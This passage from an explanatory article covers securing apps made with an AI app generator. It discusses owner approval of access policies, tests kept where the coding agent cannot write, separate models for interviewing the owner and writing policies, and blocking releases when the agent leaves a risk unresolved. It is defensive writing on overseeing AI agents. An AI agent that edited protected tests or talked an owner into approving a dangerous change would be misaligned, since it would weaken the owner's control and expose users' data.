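All of this depends on Ada's approval, and she may not be qualified to give it. Deng and colleagues similarly complain that AI agents in general leave security review to users who often can't do it. If Ada doesn't know what a policy is, she could approve a dangerous change simply because the agent says the feature needs it. Protecting the files would then add an approval step without making the app safer.

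The objection is right about SQL, since Ada can't tell from the migration above that Cara has gained anything. But Ada can answer "Should Cara be able to create a document that appears to come from you?", which no security expert can answer for her. So the request for approval should state the consequence. The tests make this possible because each test's name already describes what a particular person can or can't do.

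Ada can also concentrate on the permissions, because a mistaken permission, unlike a mistaken refusal, doesn't quickly prompt complaints. With "No" as the default, she had only 14 allowed cells to confirm in the original matrix.

She is still not an expert, and she may not realise that letting members change a document's owner also lets them give documents away, or that a view needs its own entry. If the app holds medical records or passports, she should pay someone to review the matrix and the tests before launch. Once that person has approved them, the pipeline can enforce them without an expert reviewing every change.

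### What a platform could take over

Setting up code owners and a release job is a lot to ask of someone who chose an app generator in order to avoid programming. The company behind the generator could do most of it for her:

| Step | What the platform could do | What is left for the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Test every change | Build a copy of the database, apply the change and run the suite | Nothing |
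| Protect the tests | Store them where the agent can't write | Approving changes to the rules |
| Find new tables, views and functions | Refuse to publish until each has an entry in the matrix | Answering questions about each one |
| Write the matrix and the tests | Have one model interview the owner and a different one write the policies | Confirming the answers |
| Compare old and new policies | Report in plain words who has gained access | Saying whether that was the intention |
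| Decide who may read a row | Offer examples | The whole decision |

Some existing tools do part of this job. The `diff` command in pgrls sorts each migration into one of four classes, from safe to dangerous, so a pipeline can block the most dangerous ones, according to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. Supabase's dashboard has an RLS Tester. According to a change description on Coveralls (2026), its developers were working in May 2026 on a version that tries queries in a sandbox instead of the real database.

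A platform could protect the tests and block the release more easily than Ada could, because it controls both the agent and the "Publish" button. Deng and colleagues recommend blocking the release, rather than showing a warning, whenever the agent has recognised a risk but not resolved it. A customer who can't publish may move to a competitor that doesn't check, so a platform could let owners publish anyway after they confirm a specific sentence, such as "Anyone on the internet can read your customers' email addresses."
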